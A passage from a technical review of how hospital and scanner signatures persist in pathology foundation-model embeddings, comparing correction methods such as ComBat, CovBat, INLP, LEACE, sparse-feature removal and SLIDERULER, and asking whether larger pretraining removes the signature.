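Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, ran a much larger experiment on colorectal cancer, with 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients and eight encoders. They trained classifiers on slides scanned on two devices and added two losses:

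$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{embedding}} + \lambda L_{\text{score}}.$$

The embedding loss is contrastive, like SPECTRA's, but its wrong candidates come from other patients scanned on the same scanner as the query. The score loss is the squared difference between the predictions for the two scans of a slide. It guards against later layers amplifying a small remaining difference between the two scans' embeddings into a different diagnosis.

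The main test was predicting survival for patients in a British clinical trial. Each patient had one tissue section prepared in Britain and another stained in Norway and scanned on five devices. Inconsistency is the standard deviation of a patient's scores across slides, divided by the standard deviation of scores over all patients and scanners in a separate tuning dataset. Without the added losses, it averaged 0.52 for Hibou-L, 0.45 for Phikon-v2 and about 0.25 for the other six encoders. The losses reduced it to below 0.2 for Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 and below 0.1 for the rest, while accuracy stayed similar or improved.

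Three of the five scanners in Norway were absent from the training data, so the benefit extended to scanners not used in training. However, the tuning dataset included images from all five, so the test was not completely independent of them.

Accuracy improved more clearly for predicting whether early tumors had spread to lymph nodes. With Virchow2, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and the share of patients classified the same way on both scanners rose from 83% to 97%. Henriksen and colleagues had no separate tuning set for this task, so they may have chosen $\lambda$ using the test patients, which would exaggerate the gain.

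The choice of $\lambda$ matters because a classifier can minimize the score loss by giving every patient the same score. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy in both tasks rose and then fell, while consistency kept improving. The best value ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, so developers need tuning data to set it.

Henriksen and colleagues report a larger improvement with two scanners than ScanGen achieved with six, but the studies use different cancers, tasks and measures of consistency, so they are only roughly comparable. Both methods require matched scans during training, but the finished classifier needs only one scan per slide. For lymph node prediction, Henriksen and colleagues replaced missing second scans with artificially altered copies. They expect these copies to help less than real rescans, but using copies would allow a laboratory with only one scanner to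 use the method.

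## Correcting embeddings after the encoder

Fine-tuning an encoder requires access to its weights, and it makes every stored embedding obsolete. A correction applied after the encoder avoids both problems because it adjusts existing embeddings. The main risk is that it removes information about the disease along with the site signature.

### Subtracting each site's average

Suppose an embedding is a single number, 0 for normal tissue and 1 for tumor. Scanner A adds 0.5 to every value and scanner B adds nothing. Half of the tiles from each site show tumor.

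| Site | Normal | Tumor | Site mean | Normal, corrected | Tumor, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A classifier trained at site B would put its threshold at 0.5, where site A's normal tiles lie. After each site's mean is subtracted, a threshold of 0 separates tumor from normal tissue equally well at both sites. This works because the sites have the same share of tumor. If the shares differed, part of the difference between the site means would come from disease, and subtraction would remove that part too.

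For a real embedding, the software subtracts a separate mean from each coordinate. This removes only the constant part of a scanner's effect.

### ComBat and CovBat

ComBat also corrects differences in spread, and it can take known differences between patients into account. Statisticians developed it for gene activity data, and it later became popular in brain imaging. Its input is a set of features for each patient, a site label, and covariates such as age and sex. Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, give the model for feature $v$ of patient $j$ at site $i$ as

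$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + x_{ij}^{\top}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,e_{ijv}.$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the feature's baseline, $x_{ij}$ holds the patient's covariates and $\beta_v$ their effects. The site adds $\gamma_{iv}$ to the feature and multiplies the remaining variation $e_{ijv}$ by $\delta_{iv}$. The output is

$$y^{*}_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv}-\hat\alpha_v-x_{ij}^{\top}\hat\beta_v-\gamma^{*}_{iv}}{\delta^{*}_{iv}}+\hat\alpha_v+x_{ij}^{\top}\hat\beta_v.$$

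The covariates are "protected" because the formula subtracts their estimated effects, corrects what remains, and then adds those effects back. If one site has older patients, the effect of age therefore stays in the data.

A site with few patients gives unreliable estimates of $\gamma$ and $\delta$, so ComBat shrinks them. It assumes that a site's additive shifts for all the features come from one normal distribution, with center $\bar\gamma$ and variance $\tau^2$, and pulls each estimate toward that center:

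$$\gamma^{*} = w\,\hat\gamma + (1-w)\,\bar\gamma, \qquad w = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients at the site and $\sigma^2$ the feature's variance among them. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 0.25$, a center of 0.2 and a raw estimate of 0.6. With four patients, $w$ is 0.5 and the estimate shrinks to 0.4. With 100 patients it stays at 0.58. ComBat shrinks the multiplicative terms in a similar way.

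Protecting the diagnosis makes the correction hard to apply to new patients, because the formula uses each patient's covariates, including the diagnosis, which the hospital doesn't yet know. The exception is when $\delta^{*}$ is 1, because the covariates then cancel out and the corrected value is $y - \gamma^{*}$.

ComBat also treats features one at a time, so it doesn't align the correlations between them. Chen and colleagues therefore developed CovBat, which has four steps:

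1. Run ComBat and take out the covariate effects.
2. Find the principal components of what remains, using all sites together.
3. Shift and rescale each site's scores on the leading components to match the pooled mean and variance.
4. Convert the scores back to features and restore the covariate effects.

They tested it on 62 measurements of cortical thickness from 505 participants in an Alzheimer's study, scanned at 64 sites. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then predicted three attributes. The table shows the median AUCs.

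| Data | Siemens scanner or not | Alzheimer's disease | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| ComBat | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| CovBat | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

CovBat removed the scanner information that ComBat left, but disease prediction was hardly better than with ComBat. Both corrections used the diagnoses of all participants, including those in the test set, which could have helped the Alzheimer's classifier. Fitting CovBat on only part of the data gave largely the same results.

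Embeddings are harder to correct because they have many more features. In simulations with only 25 patients per site and 48 or more features, CovBat sometimes made the site easier to detect. CovBat therefore probably needs large groups of patients or shortened embeddings to work in pathology.

### Standardizing a batch from a new laboratory

ComBat's parameters apply only to sites in the data it was fitted on. For a new laboratory, a developer can instead standardize each embedding coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over a batch of unlabeled images from that laboratory.

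Sharma and Tapadiva tested standardization on blood-cell embeddings from 15 encoders. It helped when the batch contained similar numbers of each cell type. But neutrophils dominate ordinary blood samples, so the batch mean mostly reflects them. Standardization lowered the F1 score by 0.07 with a realistic clinical mix and by 0.08 with an even higher share of neutrophils.

Their alternative, class-balanced re-standardization, uses the existing classifier to give each cell a provisional type. It averages the embeddings within each type, then subtracts the mean of those averages, so common and rare types count equally. It also divides by the spread within types. The F1 score rose by 0.059 on average, and the average over encoders improved in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mix. For some individual encoders, the score fell by up to 0.09.

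Re-centering alone produced a gain of 0.053, so rescaling contributed little. Because some provisional labels were wrong, the method achieved 61% of the improvement possible with correct labels. The classifiers also remained overconfident. Their calibration error on new datasets fell from 0.35 to 0.29, compared with 0.004 on the original dataset.

### Adversarial removal with a reversed gradient

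Adversarial removal trains a network to produce embeddings from which a second network can't identify the site. With a frozen encoder, the trainable part can be a small network placed after it. Its output $z$ goes to a diagnosis classifier and a site classifier. The site classifier learns to reduce its own loss, $L_{\text{site}}$, while the layers that produce $z$ learn to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} - \lambda L_{\text{site}}.$$

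Ordinary training uses the gradient to change each layer's weights so that the loss falls. A gradient reversal layer sits between $z$ and the site classifier. It passes the numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. If increasing a weight before this layer would help the site classifier, the reversed gradient decreases that weight. The diagnosis classifier's gradient is not reversed, which keeps the network from discarding all information.

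A site classifier may fail because it is a poor classifier, even if the embeddings still contain site information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, cite earlier work on text in which adversarial training seemed to remove an attribute, but other classifiers of the same design could still extract it. Developers therefore need to train a new site classifier on the finished embeddings.

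In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared adversarial removal with several alternatives. They trained small encoders from scratch on images in which the diagnosis matched an unrelated attribute 95% of the time. They paired pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with the patient's sex in chest X-rays, and drusen (deposits under the retina) with an artificial image filter in eye scans.

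Rebalancing samples the rare combinations of diagnosis and attribute more often during training. Disentanglement splits the embedding into a diagnosis part and an attribute part, and penalizes statistical dependence between them, measured by distance correlation or mutual information. The AUCs in the table come from test sets in which the correlation between diagnosis and attribute is reversed. The other columns show how accurately an embedding's nearest neighbors predict the attribute on balanced data, where chance is 50%. The neighbors are found using the diagnosis part, or the whole embedding for adversarial removal.

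| Method | Effusion AUC | Sex prediction | Drusen AUC | Filter prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

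Adversarial removal helped on both datasets, but the attribute could still be predicted well above chance. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone worked much better, although the attribute remained decodable. A developer who has some tumor slides from the mostly healthy hospital, and some healthy slides from the mostly tumor hospital, should therefore try rebalancing first. These encoders produced only four numbers per image, and neither attribute was the hospital an image came from, so rebalancing may not outperform adversarial removal on foundation models.

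### Linear erasure

Linear erasure replaces the adversarial contest with a projection, which removes selected directions from the embedding. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the site. If its weights form a vector $w$ of length 1, the software replaces each embedding $x$ with

$$x' = x - (w\cdot x)\,w.$$

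The score $w \cdot x'$ is now zero for every tile, so this classifier can no longer distinguish sites. Another classifier may still predict the site using a different direction, so the software trains a new one on the projected embeddings and removes its direction too. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

Many rounds of INLP can remove a lot of other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds on word embeddings with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means. The single projection gave comparable protection and changed the words' nearest neighbors less.

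*LEACE* (2023) proves that, under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean embedding. A linear classifier's average score over a site's tiles equals its score for the site's mean embedding. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss can't be lower than if every tile sat at its site's mean. If all sites share the same mean, the classifier would give every tile at that mean the same score, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

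The method of the same name, least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with the smallest possible average change to the embeddings. It first whitens them, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then removes the directions in which the site means differ and reverses the whitening:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu).$$

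$W$ is the whitening matrix, $W^{+}$ reverses it, $P$ projects onto the directions to be removed, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. With $S$ sites there are at most $S-1$ such directions.

The two-coordinate embedding $(t+s,\,t)$ from the discussion of site probes shows how the methods differ. The large number $t$ depends on the tissue, and $s$ is +1 or −1 depending on the hospital.

| Method | Embedding afterwards |
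|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(t+s/2,\;t+s/2)$ |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\;0)$ |
| Projection along the mean difference | $(0,\;t)$ |
| LEACE | $(t,\;t)$ |

One round of INLP leaves a faint trace of the hospital in the embedding, and removing that trace also removes the tissue information. LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates to calculate $s$ and subtracts only $s$.

Erasure applies the same formula to every tile, so it can correct a tile without its site label. But the disease signal survives only if some of it lies in a direction other than the one removed. In the one-dimensional example there is no other direction, so LEACE would replace every value with the overall mean of 0.75 and erase the tumor signal. Subtracting each site's mean avoids this because it uses the tile's site label.

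### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Two scanners' embeddings can have the same mean but different distributions. If one scanner's embeddings are more spread out, a nonlinear classifier can still tell the two apart by their distance from the center. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender associations fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Attention-based aggregators are also nonlinear, so a slide-level tool may still use site information after linear erasure.

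The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the correction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four encoders. On the images used to fit the correction, linear classifiers predicted the erased attributes with an AUC of exactly 0.5. On new images, their average AUC was 0.54–0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90.

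Erasing an attribute that correlates with the diagnosis can also remove evidence for the diagnosis. He et al. studied this problem with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube also showed pneumothorax, so making the average embedding the same with and without a tube removes part of the evidence for pneumothorax.

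The TC-LEACE variant equalizes the means separately among patients with and without pneumothorax. The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. In the last row, the classifier had to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
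| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE greatly reduced the accuracy of the linear diagnostic classifier but left the chest tube detectable. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost accuracy without making the tube much easier or harder to detect. The same mathematics applies to any site label, such as the hospital, that correlates with the diagnosis. TC-LEACE needs enough examples of every combination of label and diagnosis, which can be difficult to collect. Here, only about 100 X-rays showed a tube without pneumothorax, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

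### The cost of removing site directions

Whether removing site information does harm depends on how a tool uses the features. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) tested this on brain MRI scans from the ABIDE collection. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, INLP lowered the site prediction score in the encoder's final output from 0.94 to 0.066, and ComBat lowered it to 0.

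Correction did not reduce accuracy when predicting a single label for each scan. At sites left out of training, balanced accuracy for predicting a person's sex was 0.580 without correction, 0.616 with ComBat and 0.626 with INLP, but neither improvement was significant. The averaged features contained little clinical information even before correction, so the test was unlikely to detect a loss.

In the other task, segmentation, a decoder outlines brain structures using feature maps from five stages of the encoder. The Dice score measures how well the outlines overlap with a reference, with a maximum of 1.

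| Removed from the feature maps | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 |
| Site directions, last stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions, all five stages | 0.18 |
| Random directions, all five stages | 0.83 |

The score for the cerebral cortex fell from 0.830 to 0.651, but the score for the hippocampus, a small deep structure, fell from 0.832 to 0.004. Rahbar concludes that the directions that encode site also encode anatomy.

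The comparison with random directions shows that the damage didn't come simply from removing so many dimensions. But it may have occurred because site directions account for much more of the features' variation than random ones do. The decoder also learned from intact feature maps, so retraining it after the removal may recover some of the lost performance. Even so, adding this kind of correction to a finished segmentation tool without testing it would be unsafe.

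### Removing individual sparse features

A sparse autoencoder may allow a more selective removal. It rewrites an embedding as a longer list of features, most of them close to zero for any given image, in the hope that each feature then represents one recognizable thing. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, expanded the 768 numbers of H0-mini's tile embeddings into 3,840 features. The autoencoder computes the features $h$ from an embedding $z$, reconstructs it as $\hat z$, and minimizes

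$$L = \lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k h_k.$$

The sum penalizes active features, which can't be negative.

The team then trained a linear classifier to tell two scanners apart, using matched images of 8,141 prostate tissue samples. They set the features with the most weight in this classifier to zero, then trained another classifier on one scanner's images to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows the second classifier's AUC on images from both scanners and on four other sets, which differed in how the laboratory prepared or scanned the tissue.

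| Test images | Original embedding | All sparse features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two known scanners | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four unseen conditions | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| Thin sections only | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |

The gains are small. On the known scanners, most of the improvement came from the autoencoder, before the team removed any features. The best result on unseen conditions required removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features, and having fewer features to overfit could explain part of that improvement. Performance on thin sections was worse than with the original embedding at every setting, perhaps because the features that separate two scanners don't capture the effects of section thickness.

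Researchers can inspect the sparse features they remove, which is an advantage over INLP and LEACE. Witte and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the scanner-related features. Some features responded to the empty background, but many responded to similar tissue on both scanners, so even sparse features don't cleanly separate scanner from tissue.

### SLIDERULER

A scanner's effect on an embedding also varies between slides. Hou and Huang use this in SLIDERULER, which estimates the correction for one region of a slide from the slide's other regions. On SCORPION, each slide has ten regions, so nine serve as controls:

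1. For each control, find the eight most similar embeddings in a stored collection from the reference scanner. The comparison ignores the directions that vary most between rescans.
2. Subtract the average of those eight from the control, which gives a rough estimate of the scanner's shift.
3. Take the median over the nine controls.
4. Convert the median into a predicted shift for the tenth region, using a linear map learned from paired rescans, and subtract the prediction.

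The table shows the mean distance between a region's embedding and the same region's embedding from the reference scanner. A "new" scanner is one with no images in the training data. The linear map in the fourth column converts embeddings directly, without using the rest of the slide.

| Encoder and scanner | Uncorrected | Average shift subtracted | Linear map | SLIDERULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
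| Prost40M, known | 18.65 | 11.33 | 9.64 | 11.47 |
| Prost40M, new | 18.65 | 15.94 | 13.29 | 13.87 |
| DistillPath, known | 17.55 | 13.81 | 14.45 | 13.84 |
| DistillPath, new | 17.55 | 15.84 | 15.42 | 14.68 |

SLIDERULER reduced the distance by 16.3% to 38.5%, but simpler corrections matched or beat it in most comparisons. When Hou and Huang took the controls from a different slide on the same scanner, more than 90% of the improvement remained, so most of what the method corrects is shared by slides from the same scanner.

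The linear map's effects were less even. With Prost40M and a new scanner, it moved 19.6% of regions noticeably further from their counterparts, compared with 3.1% for SLIDERULER. A shorter distance doesn't guarantee better diagnoses, because a correction can also shorten it by removing differences between tissues. The study didn't test diagnostic accuracy on real slides.

### What a new hospital has to supply

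| Method | Data for developing the correction | Data from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Site means, ComBat, CovBat | Embeddings with site labels, plus any protected covariates | A batch of images, to estimate the new site's parameters |
| Class-balanced re-standardization | A classifier trained on labeled cells | More than about 32 unlabeled cells |
| Adversarial removal | Site and diagnosis labels | None |
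| INLP, LEACE | Site labels | None |
| TC-LEACE | Site and diagnosis labels | None |
| EXPOSE | Matched images from two scanners | None |
| SLIDERULER | Paired rescans from several scanners | Other regions of the same slide |

The review *Site effects how-to and when* notes that fitted CovBat parameters can be applied to new patients only if they come from known sites. The methods that need no data from a new hospital are similarly limited because they remove only the differences present in their development data. If the new hospital's stain shifts embeddings in another direction, the correction does not remove that shift. A developer can refit LEACE with a batch from the new hospital, but this changes the embeddings from every site, so the diagnostic classifier may need retraining.

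Paired rescans are practical when a hospital replaces a scanner, since it can scan old slides again on the new device. Hou and Huang needed only 32 slides to develop each correction. But rescanning a slide doesn't change its stain or thickness, so rescans don't provide the data needed to correct for differences in how laboratories prepare tissue.

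## Whether larger and more varied pretraining removes the signature

If ordinary pretraining removed the site signature once the network and its training collection were large enough, hospitals would not need fine-tuned encoders or corrected embeddings. When Kömen and colleagues compared encoders in 2024, they knew of no earlier study that had tested this in pathology. Later evidence suggests that some large encoders depend less on the hospital, but that none is free of its signature.

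### Three possible effects of scale

Larger and more varied pretraining could remove the signature, so that the hospital can no longer be identified from the embedding. It could leave the signature in place but make tissue affect the distances between embeddings more than the hospital does. Or it could improve the results of ordinary tests while leaving diagnostic tools as vulnerable to the signature as before. Each of these outcomes would produce different test results.

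| Effect of scale | Linear probe for the hospital | Neighbor scores | Training with hospital and diagnosis correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Falls to chance | Close to the maximum | No loss of accuracy |
| Dominance of biology | Stays accurate | Rise | Smaller losses |
| Concealment | Stays accurate, or fails while more flexible classifiers succeed | May rise | Losses as large as before |

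Neighbor scores may rise with either dominance or concealment, so they can't distinguish the two, but training a classifier on biased data can. Even real dominance gives only partial protection, because a classifier with enough data and little penalty on large weights can still exploit a faint signature.

### Evidence that scale helps

According to BIFOLD, the most robust of the 20 encoders in PathoROB were vision-language models and larger models trained on more diverse data. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites the same study for a correlation of 0.69 between training data size and robustness.

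The trend looks even clearer in *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), but it depends on which encoders are included. The paper plots the average robustness index (RI) of six encoders against the number of pretraining slides. RI rises with each increase in slide count, from 0.469 for Phikon-v2 (60,000 slides) to 0.861 for Virchow2 (3.1 million). A straight line fitted to the six points gives a gain of about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in slides. The line predicts about 0.37 for an encoder trained on 12,000 slides, but Midnight-12k, which is not among the six, scores 0.759.

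In *Atlas 2*, Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder of the same name, with 2 billion parameters, on the largest collection so far, 5.5 million slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic. The robustness average in the table combines the three RI datasets with a measure of consistency on PLISM, all on a scale of 0 to 100. Atlas 2-B and Atlas 2-S are small encoders distilled from Atlas 2.

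| Encoder | Parameters | Camelyon RI | Robustness average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 2 | 2 billion | 94.0 | 85.7 |
| Atlas 2-B | 86 million | 87.3 | 83.4 |
| Atlas 2-S | 22 million | 84.5 | 82.1 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 79.9 | 76.0 |
| Atlas (the predecessor) | – | 78.5 | 74.0 |

The small versions show that an encoder distilled from a larger one can be robust without many parameters. On PLISM they were slightly more consistent than Atlas 2. Alber and colleagues also changed the training method, so the gain over the first Atlas doesn't come from scale alone. Several of them helped develop PathoROB, and knowing what it measures may have influenced their choices. The RI also doesn't measure whether a probe could still identify the hospital from an Atlas 2 embedding.

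Fine-tuning on matched tiles raised Midnight-12k's average RI to 0.924, almost the same as the 0.928 that Atlas 2 reaches on the three datasets, so an RI this high does not require millions of slides. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, encoders of very different scale also converged toward an RI of 0.9.

### Successors that are no more robust

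Comparing an encoder with its successor removes some differences between developers. The table uses the Camelyon results of Grisi and colleagues. A positive median margin means tissue matters more than the hospital in the embedding of a typical tile. Hospital accuracy measures how well nearest neighbors predict the hospital.

| Encoders | Main known changes | RI | Median margin | Hospital accuracy |
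|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow → Virchow2 | Twice the slides, more magnifications | 0.751 → 0.806 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 94.4% → 95.7% |
| UNI → UNI2 | 3.5 times the slides, twice the parameters | 0.108 → 0.515 | −0.03 → 0.04 | 99.9% → 98.6% |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | At least twice the slides | 0.659 → 0.664 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 96.5% → 97.8% |
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | Ten times the slides, 3.5 times the parameters, new objective | 0.009 → 0.019 | −0.20 → −0.21 | 100.0% → 99.9% |
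| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | 3.5 times the parameters, twice the tiles | 0.057 → 0.013 | −0.09 → −0.44 | 99.9% → 100.0% |

Three successors improved, one stayed about the same and one became much worse. On the first version of the index, by de Jong and colleagues, Phikon-v2 scored below Phikon. The two Hibou encoders are the most direct evidence against a simple benefit of size, because both were trained on the same archive of more than a million slides.

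Encoders of similar scale can also differ greatly in how strongly their embeddings reflect the hospital. Prov-GigaPath and GenBio-PathFM each have about 1.1 billion parameters and were trained on 171,000 and about 177,000 slides, respectively. The hospital matters at least as much as the tissue for 47% of Camelyon tiles in Prov-GigaPath's embeddings, compared with 9% in GenBio-PathFM's, even though Prov-GigaPath was trained on more than three times as many tiles. Prov-GigaPath also has a lower robustness index (RI) than CONCH and H0-mini, which are less than a tenth of its size.

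Across the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested, the rank correlation with the median margin, calculated from their published figures, is only 0.20 for the number of slides and 0.36 for the number of parameters. The correlations are low partly because six of the encoders learned from captions or from another encoder and do well with little data of their own. Without those six, the correlations rise to 0.46 for slides and 0.72 for parameters. Model size may therefore help encoders trained from scratch on images alone, but the estimate is very uncertain because there are only 14 of them, several from the same developers.

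Other benchmarks find a weaker link with size:

- Yajnik and colleagues report correlations of 0.15–0.55 between parameters and resistance to simulated image damage, with no clear gain beyond roughly 300–600 million parameters. When they made the training and test tiles dissimilar, the correlation between parameters and accuracy was 0.22.
- *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* found no clear correlation with parameter count on a dataset called BEETLE.
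- *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested similarity judgments on six datasets. Encoders trained on more than 100 million tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer.

Yajnik and colleagues conclude that data quality and diversity matter more than parameter count. Their benchmark supports the point about parameter count, but it didn't measure data quality. It tested resistance to artificial noise and compression, and ranked Phikon-v2 among the most robust encoders. Phikon-v2 is one of the worst at separating tissue features from hospital features, so this kind of resistance is evidently a poor guide to robustness across hospitals.

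### Slides, tissues and laboratories

"More varied data" can mean more organs, diseases, scanners or laboratories. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that diversity matters more than volume for diagnostic accuracy. Its supplement measures the diversity of four pretraining collections by Shannon entropy, which is higher when the slides are spread more evenly over more categories. UNI's collection scored 4.03, Virchow2's 3.97, Virchow's 3.31 and Prov-GigaPath's 2.21. UNI has the most diverse collection of the four but the lowest median margin on Camelyon, so this kind of diversity doesn't ensure robustness to differences between hospitals.

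More laboratories could even strengthen the signature, because the contrastive reward for recognizing the source grows with the number of laboratories, $S$, as $\ln S$. The reward is zero with one laboratory, 1.1 with three and 4.6 with 100. A network trained on a varied collection can learn which tissue features stay the same across laboratories, but the usual objectives don't penalize it for also encoding the laboratory.

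All of HERO's roughly 575,000 slides come from one laboratory, Caris Life Sciences in Texas, which digitized them on three scanner platforms, yet its average RI is 0.892, above Virchow2's 0.861. HERO also scored highest among the encoders in its comparison on PLISM. It placed the matching tile among the ten most similar in 79% of cases across scanners and 42% across stains, compared with 61% and 31% for Virchow2.

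Li and colleagues balanced the tissue rather than the laboratories. Large specimens otherwise dominate a random sample of tiles. In their archive, the female genital tract accounted for 7% of slides but 27% of tiles. They sorted 1.126 billion tiles into 10,000 groups by appearance and capped the number from each group:

$$q_c = \min(n_c, L),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of tiles in group $c$. They chose the limit $L$ so that 500 million tiles remained. They also randomly changed the stain during training.

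HERO's results show that a model can score highly without slides from many laboratories. They don't show that balancing the tissue caused the high score, and Li and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the effects of archive, curation, network and training. The slides may also be more varied than "one laboratory" suggests, since a testing laboratory can receive tissue already fixed and processed at many hospitals.

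### Dominance without removal

The Camelyon results contradict the idea that larger and more varied pretraining removes the signature. Virchow2 has an RI of 0.806, but the hospital can still be identified from the nearest neighbors of its embeddings for 95.7% of tiles, slightly more than with Virchow. In de Jong and colleagues' data, linear probes also predicted the medical center slightly more accurately from the embeddings of the successors to UNI, Virchow and Phikon than from those of the original encoders.

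An embedding can have both high robustness and high hospital accuracy. Suppose it has four tight clusters at the corners of a rectangle, one for each combination of two tissues and two hospitals. The tissues are 10 units apart and the hospitals are 4 units apart. All of a tile's nearest neighbors come from its own cluster, so predicting the hospital from them is 100% accurate. But the same tissue at the other hospital is closer than different tissue at the same hospital, and the margin is (10 − 4)/(10 + 4) = 0.43. If the two distances are swapped, the margin becomes −0.43 and hospital accuracy remains 100%.

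Virchow2 has a median margin of 0.20, which means that, for a typical tile, different tissue from the same hospital is 1.5 times as far away as the same tissue from the other hospital. The order is reversed in Hibou-L, where the same tissue from the other hospital is about 2.6 times as far away as different tissue from the same hospital.

DINOv2-B serves as a control because it was trained only on ordinary photographs and could not have learned hospital signatures from slides. Neighbors in its embedding space still predicted the hospital with 91.2% accuracy, compared with 91.3–100% for the pathology encoders, so general visual features are enough to tell these two hospitals apart. The Utrecht tiles are visibly much more purple than the Radboud ones. Pathology pretraining improved tumor recognition from 92% to 93–99%, but no pathology encoder in the comparison made the hospital harder to recognize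 than it was with DINOv2-B.

Comparing UNI with UNI2 suggests that an encoder can have a higher RI without being much less sensitive to the laboratory. UNI2's average RI is 0.757, compared with 0.598 for UNI. On PLISM, however, the share of correct matches among the ten most similar tiles fell from 53% with UNI to 50% with UNI2 across scanners, and rose only from 17% to 19% across stains. UNI2 may separate tissues more strongly, so the same scanner and stain effects are smaller in comparison.

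The improvement is still more than concealment, because encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy in Grisi and colleagues' biased training experiment. But every encoder still has tiles for which the hospital matters more than the tissue. The evidence favors the second hypothesis for the best encoders, but it doesn't show that scale made them better.

### How pooled data conceal a shortcut

Hidden shortcuts are a bigger problem in tests of diagnostic tools, because they can raise the test score when pooled images are split at random.

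*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) trained a classifier to predict pneumonia from the file properties of children's chest X-rays, such as dimensions, size and compression settings, without using any pixels. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training pool, but 0.496 on the separate official test set, no better than guessing. Merging the two sets and splitting them again could therefore have given a high score to a classifier that relied on cues unrelated to the lungs.

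Pooling can also hide a correlation from a developer who looks for one. Suppose two hospitals each supply equal numbers of tumor and normal slides, and each has scanners X and Y. Hospital A scans 90% of its tumor slides on X and 90% of its normal slides on Y, while hospital B does the reverse. In the pooled data, half of the slides from each scanner and half from each hospital show tumor, so neither the scanner nor the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis. But a nonlinear classifier that recognizes both can classify 90% of the slides correctly without using any information about the tissue.

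Average accuracy also hides failures at small sites. If a tool is 95% accurate on 1,000 slides from each of nine hospitals and 55% accurate on 200 slides from a tenth, its pooled accuracy is 94%. Reporting accuracy separately for each hospital would reveal the problem, as would testing on hospitals that contributed no training data.

Pretraining on data from the test hospitals can cause a related problem, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. GPFM is the only one of the 20 encoders whose disclosed training data include CAMELYON slides, yet it has one of the lowest RIs on Camelyon.

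### Why released encoders can't settle the question

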